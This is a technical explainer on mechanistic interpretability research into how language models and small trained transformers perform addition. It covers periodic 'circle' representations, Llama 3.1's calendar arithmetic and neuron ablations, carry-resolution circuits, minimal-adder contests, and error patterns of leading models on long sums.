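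Training on addition can also produce circles, depending on how the numbers are split into tokens. In sums of up to nine digits, where each token holds three digits, every output token is a remainder after division by 1,000, and the networks developed clear circles. When each number was one token, the task didn't require remainders, and the results varied from run to run. The circles' periods also depended on the number base. Networks trained in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 learned no usable ones.

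Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested whether adjusting a model's number embeddings improves its addition. In a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, their probe misread only the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those four to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on sums involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. But the pattern is not essential in the embeddings, since OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows little sign of it there and gets only 0.05% of additions wrong.

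## Llama 3.1 using addition to work out months and weekdays

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding numbers. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. It does the addition on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like those in GPT-J, and it uses many of the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The model also represents months and weekdays as points on circles, as earlier researchers had found in language models, but it does not use those circles for this calculation, although half a turn around the twelve months would also lead from August to February.

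### Trouble after December

The researchers asked about every month, weekday and hour, with offsets of up to two full cycles (24 months, 14 days or 48 hours). These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets within one cycle | 82 | 92 | 97 |
| All offsets | 65 | 71 | 71 |
| Count stays within the cycle | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Count runs past the end | 55 | 65 | 61 |

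Llama 3.1 was much worse at working out four months after November than four months after January. The two would be equally hard if the model treated the months as a circle, so the difference suggests that it counts from a fixed start, with January as 1. Its accuracy on months was 100% when the starting month's number plus the offset came to at most 12, 68% for sums from 12 to 24, and 31% for larger sums. The errors alone don't show which method the model uses, because questions with large offsets are probably also rare in the training text.

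### Locating the addition in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a more selective form of patching, to find where the model combines the month with the offset. The method looks for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one piece of information, such as the starting month. Training adjusts these directions until swapping only the values along them produces the answer that a simple hypothesis predicts. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October.

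For months and weekdays, 8 of the stream's 4,096 directions were enough. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the offset gave the predicted answer in 93% to 99% of tests. Just after that MLP, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and swaps of the final answer began to work. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to do much of the combining. Plain sums showed a similar change at the same layer, although the search separated the two numbers less well, with 62% to 64% success.

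The researchers also used probes to look for the circle of months. They found it at the month's own token, but not reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. By then the model had already combined the month with the offset, so it probably didn't combine them by rotating this circle.

### Swapping plain sums with calendar questions

Two tasks can use the same layer in different ways. If the model forms 14 while working out the answer "February", that 14 should be interchangeable with the one it forms for "6+8=". Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping each into the other task. They had found the relevant directions for each task separately, so the swaps had not been trained to work across tasks.

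When researchers moved activity from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, Llama 3.1 tended to answer February, the 14th month counting from January. At layer 18, these swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy on comparable questions.

In the other direction, moving activity from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14. Such swaps never raised the probability of a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after the swap the model answered 3 for one and 15 for the other. If the model had gone straight to March, the moved activity would not have produced this difference. The model gave the expected number in over 60% of month swaps, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead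 of 14. The researchers suggest that these errors occur because calendar sums never require the model to represent a hundreds digit.

Swaps could also show that the model had computed the correct sum even when its answer was wrong. For example, October is month 10, so 20 months later is month 30, or June. On month questions like this that the model got wrong, the swap produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In many of these cases, then, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

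Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama makes that conversion, but it doesn't seem to use a general method for finding remainders. When they asked it directly for the remainder after dividing a sum, it did badly with most divisors, including 7, 12 and 24. It did worse than on the calendar questions even when the sums covered the same range. Perhaps Llama has learned separate links from 13 to January, 14 to February and so on, with weaker links for larger sums. That would fit the falling accuracy, and it would mean that Llama combines addition with something closer to recall.

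The weekday results are harder to interpret. Swaps from weekday questions into plain sums gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. The researchers then assumed the same shift for swaps in the other direction, which predicted the results reasonably well. In a later experiment, they got the most consistent results by treating Saturday as 0. These numberings are compatible, because if Monday is 5 then Saturday is 10, and 10 is at the same position as 0 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, the main ones for weekdays. But the researchers chose both numberings after seeing results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

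### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers searched layer 18 for MLP neurons whose output lies largely along the directions that hold the answer. They found 28 for plain sums, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The same search found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

They then set neurons in this layer to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for calendar offsets of up to one cycle. The scores for the intact model differ slightly from the earlier ones.

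| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |

The 28 neurons clearly matter, but other parts of the model must contribute too, because without those neurons it still got about a quarter of the plain sums and half of the hour questions right. With only the 28 neurons, most of the additional errors came when both numbers were large. The researchers think their search may have missed some neurons with long periods.

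Each neuron's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron adds to the circle of the same period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study, gives the positions for 6 + 8 as 0 on the circle of 2 and 4 on the circles of 5 and 10. The longer periods distinguish 14 from the other numbers ending in 4. The short periods help to separate neighbouring numbers. When the researchers removed only the two neurons of period 2, which distinguish odd from even sums, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours.

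The neurons also partly explain how a model combines the positions of two numbers, a question Kantamneni and Tegmark left open in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama's gated MLP multiplies two values, as adding angles requires. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depended mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron of period 5, for example, one value responds to hours that are multiples of 5, and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. In plain sums such as 36 + 59, however, both values depended on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

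A lookup table for the circle of 5 would need 25 neurons if it used one for each possible pair of positions. The exact trigonometric identities need only four products. In Llama, six of the 28 neurons have period 5. Each pushes the result towards some point on the circle, by an amount that varies with the two numbers, and the pushes add up to roughly the right position. This looks more like an approximate calculation than a lookup table, although Feucht and colleagues did not set out to test the difference.

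### Steering the sum

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answer by training probes to find them in plain sums, then using the probes to change the circles as the model answered calendar questions. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, so moving the circles to the positions for 6 should make the model answer June instead of July. Averaged over many questions, these changes raised the probability of the intended answers in all four tasks, although the probes were not trained on months, weekdays or hours.

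But the researchers had to make the signals on the circles about ten times their natural size. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". In a footnote, Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Steering with enlarged signals can show that later layers respond to the circles, but not that they rely on them when the signals are their normal size. The swaps and neuron removals didn't need enlarged signals, so they are better evidence that the model normally uses this mechanism.

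Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, and found quite different results. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control the answer to a sum, then swapped only the 11 closest to the circles. This recovered about 84% of the full effect in Llama and about 23% in Gemma. Moving the circles directly made the intended number the most probable answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance. Gemma's activity contains base-10 circles, but they seem to have little effect on the answer by themselves.

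### One mechanism or three

Llama 3.1's addition neurons make it more likely that the two pathways in Haiku, the rules in Llama 3 and the circles in GPT-J are largely three descriptions of one mechanism, at least in Llama 3.1, because the same neuron can fit all three. They could still be separate mechanisms, since they were found in different models using different methods.

| Neuron responds to | As a pathway | As a rule | On a circle |
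|---|---|---|---|
| Sums ending in 5 | Last digit | Remainder 5 after division by 10 | 180° on the circle of 10 |
| Sums near 95 | Rough size | Result within a range | About 342° on the circle of 100 |

The long periods give the rough size and the short ones give the remainders. Zhou and colleagues found a similar division between slow and fast waves in GPT-2.

There is a precedent for this in Haiku itself, though for counting rather than addition. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The researchers found ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. They also found that the counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in six dimensions. The features mark points on that curve, and blending the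 two or three active at a time closely reproduces the whole curve. If Haiku represents sums in the same way, "near 92" is a stretch of a curve rather than a separate rule.

Haiku's lookup features may also be less different from the circles than they appear. The argument that Haiku needs a feature for "6 plus 9" depends on its units adding their inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. The substitute model's features work like that, but Llama's neurons multiply, so they can combine two remainders without a separate entry for every pair. If Haiku's neurons can multiply too, the "6 plus 9" feature might be one piece of a smooth operation that the substitute had to break up. Testing this would require access to Haiku's neurons.

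Describing the mechanism as circles leads to different predictions than describing it as a set of unrelated rules. If a circle works as a unit, turning the circle of 10 by one step should raise the last digit by one in every sum. Unrelated rules would have no single control that does this. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva turned the circle for one digit by five steps in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which often changed the number as intended. The circles are therefore more than a convenient summary in these models. The failure to steer Gemma suggests that describing it with circles would leave out most of its mechanism.

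Two accounts that use circles can still differ on whether addition needs a carry. Levy and Geva found a separate circle for each decimal digit. With circles like these, 36 + 59 needs a carry, because 3 + 5 gives a tens digit of 8 and the answer, 95, has a 9. On a circle of period 100, adding 36 and 59 gives 95 without a carry. The neurons with periods of 20, 50 and 100 suggest that Llama 3.1 works at least partly in this second way.

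Some rules are harder to express as circles, such as the rule for results between 150 and 180 that a layer-24 neuron in Llama 3 8B follows. On a circle of period 100, these numbers have the same positions as those from 250 to 280, so the neuron needs other information to distinguish them. It also comes six layers after the step that Feucht and colleagues located. If many of the later rule neurons only help turn a finished result into a token, the circles and the rules partly describe different stages of one process. Researchers could test this by removing the 28 neurons and checking whether the later rule neurons shift to the wrong answers.

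Models may not all add in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained networks on single-token sums and found that the representations depended even on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. The case for a single mechanism is good for Llama 3.1, plausible for Haiku and weak for Gemma.

### What reuse adds to the case for computation

The calendar experiments make it unlikely that Llama 3.1 is just recalling memorised answers. Recall would not require the model to form 14 before answering February, since 14 is not a month. It also would not explain why the model has the correct sum of 30 for a question it answers incorrectly.

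The model could still have memorised the sums and use one stored table for all of its tasks, much as Haiku uses its "6 plus 9" feature for both plain sums and citations. The sums in the month questions go no higher than 36, and the training text surely contains all of them many times. Sharing between tasks is therefore evidence only against a separate table for each task. Evidence against a common table has to come from how the neurons work, such as the six that cover the circle of 5.

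Reuse also seems to matter for accuracy. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models additions and subtractions in digits and in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for problems in digits, then measured how much those neurons contributed to each answer in words. The models almost always failed when these neurons contributed little, and were right more often, though not reliably, when they contributed more.

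This suggests that the models have no good alternative method for solving problems stated in words. But de Varda and colleagues warn that finding the same neurons active does not show what those neurons compute. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token also predicted success, matching the neurons in English and outperforming them in Spanish and Italian.

Juan and colleagues tested whether Gemma shares its arithmetic between text and images, for example when it gets 52 from 17 + 35 in text or from 91 − 39 in a picture. Directions that controlled the answer in one format had only 53% of their normal effect in the other, even for the same operation. After the researchers rotated and rescaled the directions, this rose to 91%. Gemma thus arranges numbers similarly in both formats, but along different directions. The same arrangement appeared when Gemma only had to repeat a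 number, so this is evidence of a shared code for numbers but not of a shared way of adding.

A related experiment showed that Gemma, which writes one digit at a time, has the whole result in a form that later steps can use before it writes the first digit. Just before Gemma wrote 52, the researchers replaced the part of the code that does not affect the current digit with the corresponding part for 57. Gemma still wrote 5 first, but its most probable next digit became 7 in 78% of cases.

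A model with an addition mechanism may not use it well on every question that requires addition. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama the current month and the number of months left in a woman's pregnancy, then asked in which month she would give birth. Llama's accuracy was 19%, compared with 81% for the standard wording. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on the pregnancy questions to 13%.

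## Small transformers trained only to add

Any model that, like Gemma, writes a sum digit by digit from the left has to account for every carry before it writes the first digit. Small transformers trained only to add show how a network can do this and one way it can fail. Researchers also choose the sums these networks train on, whereas Haiku's training text is not public.

### One layer, five digits

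In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. There are 10 billion such questions, and the model saw about 1.8 million of them. It still did well on questions it hadn't seen, so it wasn't recalling whole sums.

The model works out each digit of the answer separately. When the researchers ablated all the attention heads at one step, usually only one digit of the answer went wrong, and a different one at each step. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the heads supply these facts:

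- the last digit of the column's own sum, such as 8 for 3 + 5;
- whether the next column to the right sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less;
- whether the column after that sums to 10 or more.

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP stores the right digit for each one, though they did not prove this. If it does, the MLP is a lookup table, but a tiny one compared with a table of all 10 billion sums.

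A column that sums to 9 needs separate treatment because it carries only if it receives a carry. In 36 + 59 the tens make 8, so nothing in the units can affect the hundreds. In 45 + 55 the tens make 9, and the carry from the units raises them to 10. The one-layer model handles 45 + 55 because it uses two columns to the right of the digit it is working out. It fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns of 9.

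In 77778 + 22222, the units make 10 and every other column makes 9. Quirke and Barez wrote the model's method out as pseudocode, and following it gives these digits:

| Answer digit | Own column | Next column | Column after that | Method gives | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred-thousands | none | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
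| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The result is 99,000 instead of 100,000. The carry from the units reaches the hundreds but not the thousands, because the thousands digit depends only on the thousands, hundreds and tens columns, which all sum to 9. The top two rows are less certain, since the model uses a variant for its leading digits that Quirke and Barez didn't work out. This uncertainty doesn't affect 445 + 555, where the method gives 0 instead of 1,000.

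In a random five-digit sum, the chance that two columns whose digits add to 9 sit just left of a column that carries is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.35%. A later one-layer model, trained to reproduce the result, failed on 12,621 of a million sums, or 1.26%. If those sums were random, the pseudocode accounts for about the right number of errors, though the similar rates don't prove that the model failed on the sums the pseudocode gets wrong.

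This model makes it hard to separate heuristics from algorithms. Its method gives wrong answers for some inputs, which makes it a heuristic by the definition that Sasaki and colleagues used for comparing quantities. But it is also a definite procedure that a person could follow with a pencil and get the same wrong answers.

### Getting the carry all the way across

The one-layer model trained faster with more examples of long carries, but its final accuracy did not improve. Extra attention heads did not improve its accuracy either. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, found that the smallest network to solve the problem had two layers with three heads each.

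The two-layer networks sort every column into one of three states. A column that sums to 10 or more always carries, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to 9 passes on whatever it receives. If sₙ is the sum of column n and cₙ is the carry out of it, then

cₙ = 1 if sₙ ≥ 10, or if sₙ = 9 and cₙ₋₁ = 1; otherwise cₙ = 0.

The answer digit for column n is the last digit of sₙ + cₙ₋₁, where sₙ is the sum of the column's two digits and cₙ₋₁ is the carry from the column to its right. In 77778 + 22222, the units sum to 10 and carry a 1. Every other column sums to 9, so the incoming carry raises it to 10, which leaves a 0 and carries a 1 to the next column. The last carry becomes the first digit of the answer, 100000.

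These are the carries of the column method, but the network needs them all before it writes the first digit. It starts classifying the columns while still reading the second number, and combines their states over a few tokens. By the time it writes that digit, it has worked out the whole chain of carries.

One of the networks also has what looks like a leftover from earlier in its training. For the hundreds digit, it works out again whether the tens column carries by itself, even though it has already resolved the carry, and uses the resolved value only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues think it learned the simple check first and added the correction later.

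In the latest version of the study they had trained 46 networks to add, subtract or do both, and 29 of these got more than 99.99% of problems right. The results for some of the networks that only add were:

| Digits | Layers | Errors per million sums |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

The 14-digit network did worse than the 15-digit one, which trained for longer, so these figures don't mark a clear limit on length.

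### What "verified" means for these circuits

Quirke and colleagues call a network "known-good" if they understand its algorithm and circuits, have identified and tested every kind of edge case, and see at most one error in a million problems. They call a group of neurons a "verified" circuit if experiments have shown that it causes the output in an understandable way, which is a good standard for interpretability but not a mathematical proof.

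By the study's statistics, a network that answers a million sums correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 3.7 per million. Random sums also almost never include the hardest cases. In a 13-digit sum, the probability that a carry starts in the units and crosses all 13 columns is about 0.45 in a trillion. The researchers have to know that such cases exist to test them deliberately, which is why their standard includes understanding the algorithm.

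*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a stricter check on a simpler task, choosing the right closing quotation mark. A solver, a program that checks logical and numerical constraints, confirmed the circuit's behaviour on every input in a set of 1,280. The 10 billion five-digit sums are too many to check one by one in this way.

The evidence is uneven across the 46 networks. Quirke and colleagues did their most thorough causal tests on four of them, and relied mainly on ablation and an automated search for the expected parts in the others. They show that the resolved carry reaches the final step and affects the digit there, but not that any single attention head picks out the column that determines the carry.

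Ablation also misled them at first. In a network that both adds and subtracts, they kept only the parts that their tests had marked as important, and the network got some digits of the subtractions wrong. The missing parts were attention heads that deliver the borrow. Removing any one of them had almost no effect in the tests because others did the same job. Restoring about ten such parts brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%.

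Networks that both add and subtract use much of the same machinery for the two operations. Quirke and colleagues built some of them around a trained addition network, and in one example 42 of the 48 inherited parts were used in addition and 40 in subtractions with a positive answer. Parts that had found the last digit of a column's sum also learned to find the last digit of its difference. Some of these networks follow an exact procedure for most of the work but also use a rough rule. The answer to a subtraction is more likely to be positive if the first number starts with 8 or 9, and the networks use this clue although it is sometimes wrong.

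### The race to the smallest adder

In early 2026, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train the smallest transformer they could that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The task grew into a public contest with separate rankings for networks that learn their weights from data and networks whose designers set the weights by hand.

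| Network | Weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first entry | Learned | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first entry | Learned | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest learned entry in the ranking | Learned | 62 | 100% |
| Zarechnev's network | Learned | 57 | 100% |
| Running-total network | Set by hand | 36 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-set entry in the ranking | Set by hand | 10 | 100% |

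A hand-set network proves that a transformer can represent addition. It doesn't show that training would ever find those weights, and the running-total network is a good example of why. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains how it works. Attention in this network weakens by a factor of ten with each step back in the text, which gives every digit its proper place value, so the network can hold the entire sum as one quantity. It then writes the answer from the left, subtracting each digit as it goes. If R is what remains and the current place is worth 10ᵏ, digit d gets the score

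−|R − (d + ½) × 10ᵏ|.

For 36 + 59, R starts at 95. In the tens place, 9 gets a score of 0 and 8 gets −10, so the network writes 9 and has 5 left for the units, where the rule needs a small adjustment. The network doesn't add columns or carry digits. Like Haiku's rough pathway, it works with the size of the whole sum, but it uses the exact size. This requires at least 11 decimal digits of precision, more than the usual 32-bit format holds. The network's designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method, partly because the very large scores would probably make training unstable.

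*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026, written with Claude) describes the 57-parameter network, which started from random weights. Its residual stream has five numbers at each position, two for the digit and three for the place, compared with 4,096 in GPT-J. The digits from 0 to 9 lie on a circle, which the designer imposed to save parameters, but they cover only 69° of it and never wrap round. The network therefore can't use this circle to add by rotation, as GPT-J is supposed to do with its circles.

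Like the remainder networks, this one groks. For roughly the first 20,000 steps of training, it gets many single digits right but almost no whole sums. Then, within a few thousand steps, it gets most sums right. Long carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev filled much of the early training with sums that carry and phased them out on a fixed schedule. With this change, all three runs of a 74-parameter version succeeded, compared with about one in ten runs of a nearly identical network without it. Three runs are too few to show that the method always works, but the improvement is probably real.

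Zarechnev compares 57 learned parameters with 36 to 40 in hand-set networks and estimates that a learned solution needs about 1.4 times as many. Compared with the 10-parameter entry, it would need 5.7 times as many. Neither ratio means much on its own, because the counts depend on the rules. Papailiopoulos's contest ignores fixed position codes and counts a weight once however often the network reuses it. The running-total network has 36 parameters if one leaves out the weights that only copy a value, and 95 if one counts everything that isn't zero. A variant called *TinyAdder* has nine, which is described in its own notes as "pushing the rules". The investment firm Paradigm runs a second contest that also counts frozen weights, according to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*.

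The 99% threshold is a poor test of carrying. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* sketches a design that would fail whenever there are three carries in a row but would still get an estimated 99.5% of sums right. Paradigm's test has 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, such as long carries, so a network could fail every edge case and still pass. Entries that get all 10,010 sums right are therefore much better evidence of an exact method than entries that only pass.

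### Digit order, position and written steps

Zarechnev's network has one layer, like the one that fails on 77778 + 22222, yet it gets ten-digit sums right. The biggest difference is that it takes in and writes its numbers with the units first. Lee and colleagues had found that this order makes addition much easier to learn, and a little algebra shows why a cascade stops being hard. Suppose a column has the digits x and y and the network has just written z. The column carried exactly when

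x + y − z is 9 or 10.

Adding a column's two digits and subtracting the answer digit already written there gives 9 or 10 if the column carried, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. In 77778 + 22222, the network writes 0 for the units, and 8 + 2 − 0 = 10, so the units column carried. It then writes 0 for the tens, and 7 + 2 − 0 = 9, so the tens column carried too. Each step needs only the column before it, however long the chain of carries, because the digit already written reflects whether that column received a carry.

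It isn't certain whether the 57-parameter network looks ahead through the input digits for carries or passes them along through its output. Zarechnev writes in one place that a one-layer network must look ahead, and in another that this version passes carries along. Either method could work when the units come first.

The more information about digit position a network is given, the less it has to learn. To add a column, it must first bring the right two digits together. The attention heads in Quirke and Barez's model learned to do this, while Zarechnev built much of it into the position codes. The units digits of both numbers and the answer share one code, the tens digits share another, and the codes are fixed before training, so the network only has to learn how to use them. But a network with codes for ten places has no code for an eleventh, which is one reason why success at the trained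 length doesn't guarantee success on longer numbers.

A network can also learn one part of addition in a general form but not another. *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a set of teaching experiments, includes a small model that was trained on sums in several number bases, each with a label, and then tested on a base it had never seen. It could still add the digits in a column, which works the same way in any base, but it could not determine when to carry. In base 7, for example, 5 + 4 must carry because 9 is more than 6. The model could have derived this threshold from its training bases only if it had learned what the labels mean.

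Written working also changes how a model learns. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a model of 86 million parameters on Indonesian text that spells out arithmetic step by step. The steps follow GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right, which suits a model that writes in the same direction. The model got over 80% of new problems right. It first learned to follow the written steps, and later began to produce intermediate results without going through them, which Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare to mental arithmetic.

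They describe these later results as retrieved from memory, which would reverse the order seen in grokking, where memorising comes first. But the model's layers could also be calculating the results without writing out the steps. Either way, a model that learned from written carries may not keep depending on them.

### From small networks to general ones

A two-layer transformer trained only to add can learn to work out a carry that passes through a dozen columns before it writes the first digit of the answer. If a much larger model fails at such a sum, the transformer design itself is not the reason.

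These small transformers are much less informative about how a general model adds. Quirke and colleagues changed 60% of their training examples to include more rare cases, gave every digit its own token and trained the network only to add. Training on ordinary text provides none of these conditions, and Llama 3 can write the answer to many sums as a single token instead of separate digits. Quirke and colleagues make "no transfer claim" to leading models, and cite the tracing of Haiku as evidence that those models add differently.

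The small networks use different methods. One resolves carries by assigning each column one of three states, another treats the sum as a single quantity, and a network that writes the units first could recover each carry from the last digit it wrote. All of these methods are exact within their range, so a general model that got every ten-digit sum right could be using any of them, or something else.

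Still, findings in small networks have carried over before. Queloz and Beckmann point out that researchers later found numbers on circles in general language models doing ordinary sums, though one might have expected them only in networks trained on remainders. Small networks can suggest what to look for in larger models. For instance, if Gemma used the three column states, it should have a distinct internal state for a column that sums to 9. Patching that state from the tens column of 45 + 55 into 35 + 55 should make the model begin its answer with a 1. The same patch into 35 + 54, where the units don't carry, should leave the first digit unchanged. This test would also help show whether carry errors in leading models come from a cascade that stops too early.

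## Leading models adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Outside researchers can't examine the internal activity of most leading models, so the main evidence about how these models add is their mistakes. Long sums give a model more chances to make mistakes. A model also can't answer them by recalling whole sums, since there are nearly 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers.

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study from February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues wrote 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits, each adding two random numbers of that length. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the right number anywhere.

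Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except the one with code, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, with models sometimes doing better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

Newer models do much better. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested several on 31 October 2026, with 20 sums at each of five lengths. The models could use up to 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and answer. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 20.

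| Model | 10 digits | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |

A model that gets 86% of sums right has about a 5% chance of scoring 20 out of 20, so these results don't show perfect accuracy at 100 digits. The improvement could come from better models, more room for written working, or both. Mohsenvand did not sort the mistakes by type, but the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits, so they probably had more than one cause.

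### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Bie and colleagues found that two types of mistake explained most of the wrong answers in their study.

In a misalignment, the model seems to add the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but if the second number is shifted one place to the right, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a misalignment if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

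In a close carry error, the model fails to carry when a column totals exactly 10, or carries when it totals 9, counting any carry the column receives. The units of 36 + 54 total 10, so an answer in the eighties would be a close carry error. So would an answer in the nineties for 36 + 53, where the units total 9. A carry mistake in 36 + 59 wouldn't count, because the units total 15. The researchers looked only at the first wrong digit from the left, since models write numbers in that direction.

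| Model | Mistakes of these two types, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made misalignment errors. A carry error usually leaves most of the answer's digits correct, but a misalignment can change nearly all of them.

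### How tokens shift a number

When models misalign numbers, they typically shift a number by one token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three digits, and both appear to split numbers into three-digit tokens. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, most often shifted a number by one digit.

GPT-5 also splits numbers into three-digit tokens, starting from the left. A 75-digit number fills exactly 25 tokens, while a 76-digit number needs another token for its last digit. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so the short token at the end seems to cause errors. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignments overall, so long tokens aren't necessarily a disadvantage.

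Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had changed the tokens directly in tests of the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the models split the first number into 830, 208 and 0, and the answer into 118, 315 and 36. The answer has one more digit than either number, so its first token starts one decimal place higher than theirs. Writing the numbers with commas, as 8,302,080 and 3,529,456, makes the tokens line up from the right. This raised accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well in GPT-3.5, so the benefit didn't depend on commas being familiar.

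Without separators, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either number. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse argue that such regular mistakes suggest an underlying algorithm rather than loose matching to similar sums. The mistakes do suggest a consistent method, but not necessarily the one taught in school, because the number of carries in a sum made little difference to accuracy.

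With separators, 24 of the 25 remaining mistakes were digits off by one, nearly always at the end of a token. A token's last digit depends on any carry from the next token, which the model has not written yet.

### Looking one column ahead

Carry errors could arise because models look ahead only one column to the right, as Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation*. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens digits, 4 and 5, make 9, so they carry only if the units do, and the units are two columns away. The model has to guess, and half the time it writes 3 instead of 4. In 147 + 293, the tens digits make 13 and carry whatever the units do, so looking one column ahead is enough. The one-layer network that Quirke and Barez studied fails in a similar way, but it looks two columns ahead.

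Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, on five kinds of three-digit sum. The models often got the first digit wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, but did well otherwise. While the models were writing the first digit, simple probes could read the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

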